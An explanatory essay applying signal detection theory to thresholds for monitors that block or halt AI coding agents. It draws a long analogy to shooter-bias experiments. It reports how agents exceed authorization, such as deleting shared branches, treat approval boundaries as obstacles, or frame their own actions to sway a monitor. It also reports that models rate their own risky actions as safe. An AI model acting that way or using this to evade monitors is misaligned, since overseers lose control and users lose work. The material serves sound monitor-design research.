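# Choosing thresholds for automated monitors that can halt or flag an AI agent

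## What an agent monitor decides and how its errors are measured

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending data over a network. An agent monitor is a separate automated system that judges those actions and can step in when one looks harmful. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each built a monitor into their coding agents to take over approvals that users had previously given by hand. Every monitor needs a threshold, which is the amount of evidence required for it to act. Lowering the threshold lets less harm through but interrupts more legitimate work.

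Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a codebase. Some branches exist only on the user's machine, while others are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to select among them, and issued a command to delete the matches.

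The command alone doesn't show whether the user wanted that or meant only the local copies, in which case other people lose their work. Anthropic's monitor blocks the command because the request was vague and the deletion is destructive and irreversible. A user who did mean the shared branches then has to explain after the refusal.

### What a monitor receives and what it can do

Auto mode, Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent Claude Code, launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). A second model, the classifier, takes the user's place in reviewing actions before they run. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, interactive sessions now start in auto mode by default, and file reads and most edits inside the project folder are exempt from review.

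OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks its commands can reach. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's guide to its monitor, describes a second Codex agent that rules on each request to go outside the sandbox and gives a reason. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that they separated the two roles because an agent under pressure to finish its task tends to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle.

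Both companies were responding to the fact that people stop reading approval prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The two monitors work from different evidence. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes tool results because a file or web page may contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier lacks some context. If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Anthropic has since restored a little of this context. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work,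 Claude Code checks whether there is any and shows the classifier the answer. OpenAI's reviewer does receive relevant tool results, along with the agent's visible messages but not its hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks.

A monitor also judges only the actions that reach it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and went ahead without review, and the other 720 went to the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues point out that a model hiding its intentions could do damage inside the sandbox, where the monitor's threshold would have no effect. The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is calculated over the 720 reviewed actions or all 10,000.

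Once a monitor has judged an action harmful enough, it can flag the action, block it, or halt the agent. Flagging an action means letting it run and marking it for later review. Anthropic has a safety pipeline, separate from auto mode, that flags whole sessions. Auto mode does something similar when a subagent, a helper that does part of the main agent's job, returns its results. The work is already done by then, so the classifier attaches a warning to the results and passes them on.

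Blocking means refusing one action while letting the agent continue. Both products give the agent a reason for the refusal and tell it to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. A mistaken block therefore often means only that the agent has to try again.

Halting stops the agent altogether. Codex aborts the current turn after 3 denials in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews. Auto mode pauses after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session and returns to asking the user. For runs with no user present, Anthropic originally had the program shut down at that point. According to the current documentation, the monitor now refuses the action and the agent keeps working. All these rules count mistaken blocks the same as correct ones, so a monitor with a low threshold for blocking will also halt agents more often, even if the halting rule is unchanged.

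### Evidence, a threshold and four outcomes

Signal detection theory is the standard account of decisions like these. It came out of engineering work in the 1950s on signals in noisy channels, and psychologists then used it to study perception. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with the example of someone walking on a foggy night who hears something like footsteps and half sees an outline ahead. Together, these impressions give the walker evidence of some strength that somebody is there. The strength varies even when the street is just as empty, because the fog and the walker's senses vary. An occupied street yields more evidence on average than an empty one, but occasionally the empty street yields more.

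The same picture fits a monitor that scores every action by how harmful it looks. The scores of harmless actions form a hump around a low average, and the scores of harmful actions form another around a higher average. The humps overlap, so a routine deletion of temporary files may well score higher than a quiet upload of a password to a familiar-looking address. The threshold is a line drawn across both humps, and the monitor raises an alarm, which may be a flag, a block or a halt, on every action that scores above it. Four outcomes are possible.

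| | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor lets the action pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless action | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of harmful actions on which the monitor raises an alarm, and the miss rate is the share on which it doesn't. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions on which it raises an alarm. Engineers often call the hit rate "recall", the miss rate the "false-negative rate" and the false-alarm rate the "false-positive rate". At a given threshold, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate completely describe the monitor's performance, as Stanislaw and Todorov explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999). Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The hit rate can rise while the false-alarm rate falls only if the monitor's scores for harmful and harmless actions overlap less.

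Many monitors output only a yes or no, with no visible score, but they still have a threshold, which designers sometimes set in words. Auto mode's classifier has two stages that receive the same input except for the final instruction. The first stage is instructed to "err on the side of blocking" and to answer with a single word. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about the same action before answering. Radiologists adopted a similar arrangement decades ago, after finding that specialists read the same X-ray differently, partly because they required different amounts of evidence. They learned to review all the images with a low threshold, then re-examine the positive ones with a higher one. The parallel is loose because auto mode's second stage also reasons more than the first, so it may separate the cases better as well as apply a different threshold.

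It helps to distinguish changes in the evidence from changes in the threshold. A Claude Code user can clear many blocks by approving the action in the conversation, but the approval has to be specific. "You can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of a branch) does not lift the block, but a message that also names the branch can. In the theory's terms, the more specific message lowers that action's score without changing the threshold for other actions.

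### Measuring sensitivity and the threshold separately

We can compute two separate measures from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate FA. Sensitivity, written d' ("d-prime"), measures how well a judge separates harmful from harmless cases, regardless of where the threshold is. The criterion, written c, measures where the threshold is.

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

For a proportion p, z(p) is the number of standard deviations above the middle of a standard bell curve at which a share p of the area lies to the left. Half the area lies left of the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. Ninety percent lies left of a point 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so z(0.9) is 1.28, and by symmetry z(0.1) is −1.28.

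The formulas follow from the picture of two humps. Put the average harmless score at 0 and the average harmful score at d', and let both humps be bell curves with a spread of 1. Call the position of the threshold t. The false-alarm rate is the part of the harmless hump to the right of t, which makes −z(FA) equal to t. The hit rate is the part of the harmful hump to the right of t, which makes z(H) equal to d' − t. Adding the two distances gives d', the gap between the averages. The formula for c works out to t − d'/2, the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the humps. A c of 0 means the threshold sits exactly at the midpoint. A positive c means the monitor needs more evidence than that before it raises an alarm, and a negative c means it needs less. (Textbooks vary here: Landy measures c from the average of the harmless hump, so the same threshold gets a different number.)

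In an invented example, two monitors judge the same 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless actions. Monitor A catches 90 of the harmful actions and raises 100 false alarms. Its hit rate is 0.90 and its false-alarm rate is 0.10, so d' is 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.56, and c is 0. Monitor B catches 75 and raises 30 false alarms. Since z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.03) is −1.88, its d' is also about 2.56, but its c is about 0.60.

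Monitors A and B separate harmful from harmless actions equally well, even though A has a higher hit rate and B has a lower false-alarm rate. Lowering B's threshold by 0.6 would give it the same hit and false-alarm rates as A. A third monitor that caught 90 harmful actions and raised only 30 false alarms would separate them better than either, with a d' of about 3.16.

Overall accuracy hides all this. A judges 990 of the 1,100 actions correctly (90%) and B judges 1,045 correctly (95%), but B scores higher only because most of the test actions are harmless. With 1,000 actions of each kind and the same two rates, A would still be right 90% of the time and B would drop to 86%. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for language models that check other models' work, a single accuracy score cannot show whether a checker has become better at telling good work from bad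 or just flags work more often. The paper also warns that "sensitivity" in machine learning often means the hit rate, which a monitor can raise to 100% by blocking everything, even though its d' would then be zero.

The right fix for a monitor's errors depends on whether they come from its sensitivity (d') or its threshold. In an example from Stanislaw and Todorov, factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This is usually because they start to require more evidence before rejecting an item, so remedies for declining perception would fail. Likewise, a monitor with a good d' but a badly placed threshold needs a new threshold, while one with a poor d' needs better evidence or a better model.

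Moving the threshold alone, with d' fixed at 2.56, traces out a whole series of possible monitors:

| Criterion c | Hits (of 100 harmful) | False alarms (of 1,000 harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.60 | 97 | about 250 |
| 0 (monitor A) | 90 | 100 |
| 0.60 (monitor B) | 75 | 30 |
| 1.20 | 53 | 7 |
| 1.80 | 30 | 1 |

The tradeoff between hits and false alarms changes down the table. Moving from the first row to the second loses 7 hits and removes about 150 false alarms, while moving from the second-to-last row to the last loses 23 hits and removes only 6 false alarms. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how common harmful actions are and how bad each kind of error is, which d' and c don't measure.

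The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these points with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. It rises from the lower left corner to the upper right as the threshold falls. A monitor that guesses at random stays on the straight diagonal between those corners. A higher d' bows the curve further toward the upper left corner, where every harmful action triggers an alarm and no harmless one does.

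The area under the curve summarizes sensitivity across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. That chance is about 96% for a d' of 2.56 and 50% for random guessing.

When a developer reports that a change "improved" a monitor, the change may only have moved the monitor along the curve. Anthropic tested a version of its classifier that received only tool calls, without the user's messages. That version missed the fewest harmful actions of any it tested, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. A lower threshold also produces fewer misses and more false alarms, so we would need both rates for both versions to tell whether sensitivity had changed too.

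One practical difficulty with d' is that z is infinite for a rate of exactly 0 or 1, and small tests often produce such rates. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, uses a common correction, which adds half a case to the count of alarms and one case to the total. A monitor that catches 20 of 20 harmful actions then gets a hit rate of 20.5/21, or 0.976, and a z of 1.98. One that catches 200 of 200 gets a z of 2.81. So when a monitor scores perfectly, its d' depends partly on how many cases the testers used.

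The other difficulty is that d' stays the same at every threshold only if the scores of harmful and harmless actions both follow bell curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov regard equal width as an especially doubtful assumption. Suppose harmful actions are more varied, and their scores spread twice as widely as those of harmless ones. Each time the threshold rises by one standard deviation of the harmless scores, the computed d' rises by half a unit, although the monitor is no better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

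There is some evidence that language models' scores have unequal spreads. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) fitted signal detection theory to three small open models that answered factual questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence. One slope in the analysis, which would be 1 if the spreads were equal, ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. These figures do not transfer directly to monitors, because answering trivia is a different task from judging an agent's commands, but they are a reason to check whether a monitor's spreads are equal. The check needs graded scores, since a monitor that outputs only "allow" or "block" at one fixed threshold gives a single point on the ROC curve, which is not enough to compare the spreads.

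Psychologists have used d' and c for more than twenty years to study decisions to shoot, in experiments that give people a moment to judge whether a person on a screen holds a weapon. Like a monitor, the participant has ambiguous evidence and little time, and can do harm in two ways. The participant may shoot an unarmed person or fail to stop an armed one, and a monitor may stop legitimate work or let an agent destroy it. The experiments also test whether pressure makes people worse at telling armed from unarmed people (a change in d') or only more willing to shoot (a change in c). The designer of a monitor needs to make the same distinction before changing anything. But a language model has no body to protect or reflexes to restrain, and its training differs from a police officer's. Its errors may follow the same pattern for other reasons, or a different pattern, and only measurements on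 monitors can settle which.

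## Shooter experiments: seeing less well or alarming more readily

In February 1999, four plainclothes police officers searching the Bronx for a rape suspect ordered Amadou Diallo, a 22-year-old West African immigrant, not to move. Diallo, who was unarmed, reached into his pants pocket. The officers believed he was reaching for a gun and fired 41 shots, killing him. Correll, Park and colleagues (2002) begin *The Police Officer's Dilemma* with this case and ask whether the officers would have responded differently if Diallo had been White.

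Nobody can answer that for one shooting. With many repetitions of the same decision, researchers can answer the narrower question of whether a man's race makes it harder to see what he is holding (a lower d') or makes people shoot on weaker evidence (a lower c). To get the repetitions, Correll and colleagues built a simple video game, which psychologists now call the first-person shooter task.

### The 2002 game

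In the game, the player sees a few seconds of empty scenes, such as parks, train stations and hotel entrances, before a man appears in one of them. He holds either a gun or a harmless object (a can, camera, cell phone or wallet). The player has less than a second to press one button to shoot or another to hold fire. Twenty young men, ten Black and ten White, posed for the pictures, and each appears twice with a gun and twice without. Men of both races are therefore armed in half of their pictures, so race doesn't help the player decide. Players win and lose points, and they lose the most for failing to shoot an armed man.

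In the first study, 40 students had enough time to get nearly every decision right, and race showed up mainly in their speed. They shot armed men about 10 milliseconds sooner when the man was Black, and held fire on unarmed men about 11 milliseconds sooner when the man was White. Study 2 tightened the time limit so that players would make more mistakes. These are the averages for the 39 students in the analysis ("targets" are the men in the pictures):

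| | Black targets | White targets |
|---|---|---|
| Misses (of 20 armed) | 1.48 | 2.46 |
| False alarms (of 20 unarmed) | 3.29 | 2.40 |
| All errors (of 40) | 4.77 | 4.86 |
| Sensitivity d' | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Criterion c | −0.24 | 0.03 |

Players told guns from other objects equally well whether the man holding them was Black or White, but they used a lower criterion for Black men, meaning they needed less evidence to shoot. They shot about 16% of the unarmed Black men and 12% of the unarmed White men, and failed to shoot 7% of the armed Black men and 12% of the armed White men.

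An accuracy score would not have shown this, because players made the right decision about 88% of the time for both Black and White men. The extra false alarms almost exactly offset the smaller number of misses. For the same reason, *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses d' and c to score AI models that judge whether two photographs show the same individual animal.

The criterion also shifted, with no difference in d', in two of the other experiments in the 2002 paper, though the shift was smaller (−0.17 against −0.09 in one, −0.02 against 0.07 in the other). Players seem to have noticed a man's race without paying much attention to him. After Study 2, they recognized the faces they had just seen no better than chance.

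Correll and colleagues left six problematic pictures out of the results they reported for Study 2. More than 90% of the players shot one unarmed Black man, and another man had a stripe on his shorts that looked like a gun. When the researchers repeated the analyses with the pictures included, the difference in how often players shot unarmed Black and unarmed White men was no longer statistically significant, but the shift in the criterion remained. A few odd items can produce a good part of a false-alarm rate, so anyone testing a monitor on a few dozen harmless actions should check which ones set it off.

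Correll and colleagues concluded that players set a lower threshold for Black men, but button presses alone cannot distinguish this from another explanation. Every Black man, armed or unarmed, might look slightly more threatening to the player, by 0.27 of a standard deviation, while the threshold stays the same. Both distributions would then shift right by the same amount, which would also leave d' unchanged and lower c by 0.27.

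### A harder task, where discrimination suffered too

Greenwald, Oakes and Hoffman (2003), in *Targets of discrimination*, found that race affected both measures. Their players took the part of a plainclothes officer and had three options instead of two. As men popped up from behind dumpsters, players had to shoot armed criminals with a mouse click, send armed fellow officers a safety signal with the spacebar, and do nothing when they saw citizens, who held a camera, a beer bottle or a flashlight. Everyone wore street clothes, so only race separated criminals from officers. The criminals were White and the officers Black in half of the rounds, and the reverse in the other half.

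The 106 students were worse at telling guns from harmless objects when a Black man held them, and readier to treat whatever he held as a gun. The two effects were about the same size, 0.31 and 0.27 on a scale where psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The readiness to see a gun agrees with the 2002 result, but the poorer ability to tell guns from harmless objects does not. It appeared whether the Black men with guns were criminals or officers.

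Greenwald and colleagues suggest, without claiming to have shown it, that the difference comes from how demanding the task was. If Black men drew more of the players' attention, players might have had enough left for the object in an easy game but not in a hard one. Their game was harder. Even in the last round, players responded correctly and in time to 69% of the guns and wrongly to 33% of the harmless objects, a d' of roughly 0.9, compared with almost 2.5 in the 2002 game. Their players also had to notice race to choose between shooting and signalling, whereas Correll's players could have ignored it.

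The 2002 pattern, in which the threshold shifts without a change in discrimination, may hold only when the task is not too demanding. It is therefore risky to test how an irrelevant cue affects a monitor using only easy cases.

### Moving the criterion with a news story or a background

If the criterion depends on how dangerous things seem, experimenters should be able to move it without changing the men or the objects. Correll's group tried this in two ways.

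In *The influence of stereotypes on decisions to shoot* (2007), Correll, Park and colleagues had 70 students read a newspaper article about a string of armed robberies. The students believed they were in a memory experiment and that the shooter game was there to distract them. Half read that the robbers were two Black men and half that they were two White men, with matching police sketches. The articles were otherwise identical.

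In *Dangerous enough*, Correll, Wittenbrink and colleagues (2010) changed the background scenes instead. Fifty-five students played the game once with the usual backgrounds and once with dilapidated buildings, dumpsters and subway stations covered in graffiti. The researchers had already checked with other students that objects were about as quick to spot in the threatening scenes as in the ordinary ones. Without that check, a change in errors might have come from more cluttered pictures.

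| Condition | c for Black targets | c for White targets |
|---|---|---|
| Article about Black robbers | −0.22 | 0.05 |
| Article about White robbers | −0.19 | −0.12 |
| Ordinary backgrounds | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| Threatening backgrounds | −0.10 | −0.06 |

In both experiments, the criterion for White men dropped while the criterion for Black men hardly moved, and d' did not change significantly. After the article about White robbers, and against the threatening backgrounds, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant, but it had shrunk only because players had become more willing to shoot White men. Someone who tracked only the gap between the groups could have mistaken either change for an improvement.

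The newspaper experiment had no neutral article, so on its own it cannot show whether the story about White robbers lowered the criterion for White men or the story about Black robbers raised it. The first seems more likely, because the criterion for White men after the story about Black robbers, 0.05, is close to the values for White men in the 2002 game and against ordinary backgrounds.

Correll and colleagues propose that the criterion for Black men did not change because one sign of danger is enough to put a player on the defensive, and further signs add little. On this account, race had already lowered the criterion for Black men, as the graffiti lowered it for White men. The effects are small, however. Threatening backgrounds raised the share of unarmed White men whom players shot from 13.4% to 14.9%, and cut the share of armed White men they failed to shoot from 14.0% to 11.2%. The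 difference between the backgrounds' effects on the two criteria was only just statistically significant. The direction is more believable than the exact size, since two quite different manipulations produced the same pattern.

Neither the article nor the graffiti carried any information about what the next man was holding.

### Police officers, civilians and practice

Police officers, unlike students, train to make this decision and may have to make it at work. In *Across the Thin Blue Line*, Correll, Park and colleagues (2007) gave the game to 124 Denver officers, 113 officers from 14 states attending a training seminar, and 127 Denver residents whom they recruited at motor vehicle offices.

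All three groups showed a similar degree of racial bias in speed. The officers at the seminar, for example, took 552 milliseconds on average to shoot an armed Black man and 560 to shoot an armed White man. They took 648 milliseconds to hold fire on an unarmed Black man and 635 on an unarmed White man.

The decisions themselves looked different:

| | c for Black targets | c for White targets | d' (Black / White targets) |
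|---|---|---|---|
| Denver residents | −0.09 | −0.03 | 3.12 / 3.24 |
| Denver officers | −0.03 | 0.01 | 3.54 / 3.50 |
| Officers at the seminar | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.42 / 3.43 |

The residents had a significantly lower criterion for Black men than for White men. The officers at the seminar did not, and the difference among Denver officers was not significant (p = 0.07). Officers were also better than residents at telling guns from other objects. A second study of 31 officers and 45 residents, with a tighter time limit, gave a similar result. The residents' criterion was −0.30 for Black men and −0.19 for White men, while the officers' criteria did not differ significantly.

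The studies support the conclusion that officers discriminated guns from other objects better and were less ready to shoot overall. The usual summary, that officers show bias in their speed but not in their decisions, somewhat oversimplifies the data. In the first study, the overall test of whether the racial difference in c varied among the three groups was not significant. In the second, the corresponding test narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). The Denver residents in the first study were also slightly but significantly worse at telling guns from other objects when the man was Black, so sensitivity did not stay constant in every group.

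A third study tested whether practice could explain the officers' results. Fifty-eight students played two rounds on one day and two more two days later. On each day, the racial difference in the criterion was present in the first round and gone by the second, so the improvement did not last between sessions. The racial difference in speed persisted throughout.

Practice therefore seems to help players overrule their first reaction without getting rid of it. Singh, Axt and colleagues tested this idea in *When Practice Fails to Reduce Racial Bias in the Decision to Shoot* (2020) by distracting practiced players. Some students played 116 practice trials and others went almost straight to the test. All of them then played while hearing spoken digits, and in the hardest condition they had to say whether each digit was higher or lower than the last. The extra mental work eliminated the benefit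 of practice and racial bias increased, which suggests that a correction that takes effort can fail when a person has another task to do.

### How much the game can show

Pressing buttons in a laboratory is very different from being a police officer with a gun. James, James and Vila (2016) point out in *The Reverse Racism Effect* that "don't shoot" in the game takes the same movement as "shoot", whereas an officer who decides not to fire does nothing. Still pictures also leave out how a suspect moves and whether he complies. The law also does not let officers shoot people merely for having a weapon.

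James and colleagues tested 80 patrol officers from Spokane, Washington, with filmed scenes played by professional actors. The officers used real handguns converted to fire infrared pulses. They were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed White ones and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed White ones, the reverse of the pattern in the game. Yet these officers had shown bias against Black people on the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort faces and objects when the two share response keys.

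A higher threshold for shooting Black suspects would produce slower shots at armed men and fewer shots at unarmed men. Officers may set a higher threshold because they worry about the consequences of shooting a Black suspect, an explanation James and colleagues draw from earlier interviews with officers. The simulator is much closer to police work than the game is, but the officers came from a single department and knew they were taking part in an experiment. As in the game, half of the simulator's scenarios called for deadly force, a far larger share than an officer meets on patrol.

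Cesario (2022), in *What can experimental studies of bias tell us about real-world group disparities?*, argues more broadly against using such experiments to explain why outcomes differ between groups. Real decision-makers have information that the experiments remove, and it may far outweigh the effect of race. Some shooter research supports this. In one experiment that Harman, Zhang and Greening (2019) review in *Basic Processes in Dynamic Decision Making*, racial bias disappeared when players received information beforehand, much as an officer would from a dispatcher. Cesario adds that differences in outcomes have other causes, including how the people involved behave, and that experiments in which people differ only by race cannot be used to compare the effects of those causes with the effect of bias. Finally, bias appears in the laboratory under particular conditions, such as unclear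 evidence and little ability or motivation to correct a first impression, and researchers rarely check whether real decisions meet those conditions.

*The logic of challenging research into bias and social disparity* (2022) replies that biased decisions in the laboratory matter socially even if the experiments leave out context. It also argues that Cesario asks too much of research that tries to trace complex links between individual decisions and society-wide outcomes. In *Reply to the commentaries* (2022), Cesario says that most of the defenders did not address the main arguments.

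Cesario objects that the game cannot show how much of the racial gap in police shootings comes from the officer's final decision, and this objection is hard to answer. But Cesario accepts that the experiments can reveal something about stereotyping itself. That is enough for the comparison with monitors, which relies only on the finding that a cue can shift c while d' stays the same, at least under some conditions. Greenwald and colleagues suspected as early as 2003 that the methods of these experiments might be more useful than their explanations.

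A separate doubt is whether the game measures anything stable in a person. *Towards a Process-level Understanding of Correspondence among Indirect Measures* (Laukenmann and Calanchini, 2025) compared three laboratory tests of racial bias on the same 372 students: a version of the shooter game, a weapon identification task in which a face flashes up before a gun or tool, and the Implicit Association Test. Earlier comparisons had found weak agreement, but the tests had used different pictures, time limits and numbers of trials, so Laukenmann and Calanchini made these as similar as they could.

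On average, students showed bias on all three tests, but a student's bias on one test only weakly predicted the same student's bias on another. The correlation between the shooter game and the weapon task was 0.18 when bias was measured by errors, so one score accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.15 when bias was measured by speed. Neither task's bias score correlated with the Implicit Association Test. The correlation between the shooter game and the weapon task was higher, at 0.38, in a statistical model that separated controlled responding from automatic tendencies, but that estimate is very uncertain (0.09 to 0.66).

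The measure of controlled, accurate responding was much more consistent across the three tests, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.65. The group averages in the earlier experiments still stand despite the weak agreement on bias, because an effect can be real on average even when a short test ranks individuals badly. But a person's bias score in one task is not a safe guide to their bias in another. If monitors are anything like this, a benchmark may give a fair idea of how well a monitor will tell harmful actions from harmless ones in other settings, but a poor idea of which cues will make it raise alarms more readily.

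### The same shift in a monitor

Monitor A from the earlier example catches 90% of harmful actions and raises an alarm on 10% of harmless ones. Suppose it monitors an agent that is helping students with coursework in a folder named "exploits". The folder's name is unrelated to whether an action is harmful, but it raises the score of every action in the folder by 0.27, the size of the difference in the 2002 game.

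Inside that folder, the hit rate rises to 94% and the false-alarm rate to about 16%, but d' stays at 2.56. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions, accuracy would fall from 90% to 89%, which few testers would notice, but the students would get over 50% more false alarms.

A designer who saw only the complaints might raise the threshold for every action by 0.27. That would restore the folder's old rates but cut the hit rate everywhere else from 90% to 84%. Making the monitor equally suspicious of all folders would also remove the difference, as the story about White robbers did. A better remedy is to hide the folder's name from the monitor or correct the scores for the name's effect.

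To find such a cue, testers can borrow the design of the game, in which the same men appeared with and without guns. They would run a set of harmful and harmless actions under both folder names and calculate d' and c separately for each name. Comparing the results shows whether the name shifts the monitor's threshold, makes harmful and harmless actions harder to tell apart, or does both, as race did in Greenwald's harder task.

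The game's designers could arm half of each group so that race did not predict who was armed. A monitor's designer can't control how often real actions are harmful, and has to find out whether actions in one folder are harmful more often than actions in another. If they are, some extra suspicion of actions in that folder is justified.

A human player gives only a button press, so Correll's group could not tell whether the player had a lower threshold or a stronger impression of threat. A monitor that reports a score for each action is easier to study, because its designer can check directly whether the cue raised the scores.

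## What moves the criterion of an AI monitor

Language models that judge other models' work shift their criterion much as people do in the shooter game. Researchers have moved the criterion by changing the agent's description of its work, the wording of the question, the earlier conversation and the version of the model. Some of these changes also affect how well a model tells good work from bad. Most of the evidence comes from models that check recommendations, mathematics or code, and less comes from monitors that watch agents use tools.

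### An account of careful checking

Agents often explain how they checked their work, and a monitor that reads an agent's messages will read these explanations. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of such explanations on five language models that acted as overseers, accepting or rejecting an assistant's restaurant recommendations. They built 19 tasks from real Yelp reviews. In one, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville that is cheap and has good food and service. The correct recommendation meets all three requirements. The faulty one, Chateau West, is too expensive, and a clearly visible review describes an "$80 substandard meal for two".

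Within each task, the reviews and the two recommendations stayed the same while the researchers varied the presentation. The assistant's account of its checking had four levels:

- no account
- a four-step summary
- a walk through every requirement
- the same walk plus a claim to have re-examined the requirement that the faulty restaurant fails

The reviews appeared with or without a label naming the restaurant. Each overseer judged every combination three times, giving 4,551 usable judgments. Rejecting a faulty recommendation counts as a hit, and rejecting a correct one counts as a false alarm.

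The accounts did not fool the overseers, which rejected at least 99% of the faulty recommendations at every level. In 98% of these rejections they also named the right requirement. But three of the five models rejected many more correct recommendations as the account grew more elaborate:

| False-alarm rate | No labels: no account | No labels: fullest account | Labels: no account | Labels: fullest account |
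|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The two frontier models in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed little. Without labels, one rose from 22% to 30% and the other from 26% to 37%, and neither trend was statistically significant. Both come from the same developer and differ from the other three models in many ways, so the cause cannot be determined from this study.

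Labels helped because an overseer cannot tell which of four restaurants an unlabelled complaint about prices refers to. The overseers gave this as their reason for about 60% of the false alarms without labels, and never gave it with labels. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the overseer cited real criticisms in the reviews. In most of the others, the overseer rejected a restaurant because no review confirmed that it met some requirement. MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Next-80B did this more often when the account was more detailed, perhaps because each claimed check gave them one more thing to confirm.

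Qwen3-Next-80B's average stated confidence was almost the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9). Gemma-3-27B's average was lower for wrong rejections (75.6) than for correct acceptances (91.3). A designer could therefore send Gemma's low-confidence rejections to a second check, but the same filter would help very little with Qwen.

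Without labels, accuracy across all five models fell from 80% with no account to 70% with the fullest one. The criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.58, while d' rose from 2.42 to 2.68. Chen and colleagues conclude that the overseers became more suspicious without becoming less able.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The overseers caught nearly every error from the start, so a lower threshold could catch few more. The pooled d' held up because four misses among about 285 faulty recommendations disappeared. Had those four remained, it would have fallen to about 1.9. The published figures imply that Qwen3-Next-80B caught every error both with no account and with the fullest one. The formulas then give a d' that falls from about 2.2 to 0.7, but with a perfect hit rate, the true d' could be much higher than either number. A test with harder errors, some of which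 the overseers missed, would allow a better estimate.

The models could also always see the evidence against each faulty restaurant. The experiment therefore shows that a false account does not make these models ignore evidence they can see, but not whether an account could hide an error they cannot check.

### Why Anthropic hides the agent's words

Anthropic had the opposite worry, that an agent's claim such as "this target is definitely agent-owned" would lead auto mode's classifier to allow a deletion, so it withholds the agent's prose from the classifier.

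Anthropic also tested a version that included both the prose and the tool results. It did worse on a set of real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorized, though Anthropic gives no figures. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to frame its own conduct. The classifier should have blocked every action in the test set, so the drop presumably means more misses, but it doesn't show whether false alarms changed.

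In Chen's experiment, the assistant's account caused false alarms, while Anthropic expects the agent's account to cause misses. Both can be right because the judges differ in what they can check. Chen's overseers could check the assistant's claims against the reviews, and the extra claims gave them more to doubt. Auto mode's classifier often can't check who owns a file or a job, so it would have to take the agent's word or ignore it. Chen's accounts also came from templates, whereas an agent can tailor its explanation to the action it wants approved.

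The two dangers would also affect the measurements differently. If an agent reassured the monitor equally about every action, all the scores would fall together, raising c and leaving d' unchanged. If it argued hardest for its most questionable actions, the scores of harmful actions would fall most, and d' would fall too. Chen and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with concealed errors to test whether the same account can produce suspicion in one case and misplaced trust in the other.

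Hiding the account guards against both problems but gives the monitor less information. Labels like Chen's could restore some of it. Each label shows the overseer which restaurant a review describes without adding any argument about the recommendation. Similarly, a trusted program could label the name "job abc123" as coming from a list of the user's own jobs, so the monitor would have the name's source without reading the agent's case for cancelling the job.

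Designers disagree about what to leave out of the monitor's input. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), which studies how to detect agents that secretly pursue their own goals, removes the agent's internal reasoning but keeps tool outputs. It removes the reasoning because training can make it illegible, it may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and future models may not write any. Tool outputs can show the monitor what an action did, but they are also where Anthropic expects hostile instructions to appear. A threshold chosen for one format has no particular meaning in the other, because the monitor is scoring different evidence.

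### Earlier turns in the conversation

The same action can also receive a different score depending on where it appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of code and other actions, which appeared either in a user's message in a new conversation or as something the model itself had just done.

Models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in the conversation as their own. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve code influenced by a hostile instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. The effect came from the action's position in the conversation, and merely telling a model that it had written the code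 made little difference. The effect was strongest when the model had actually produced the action.

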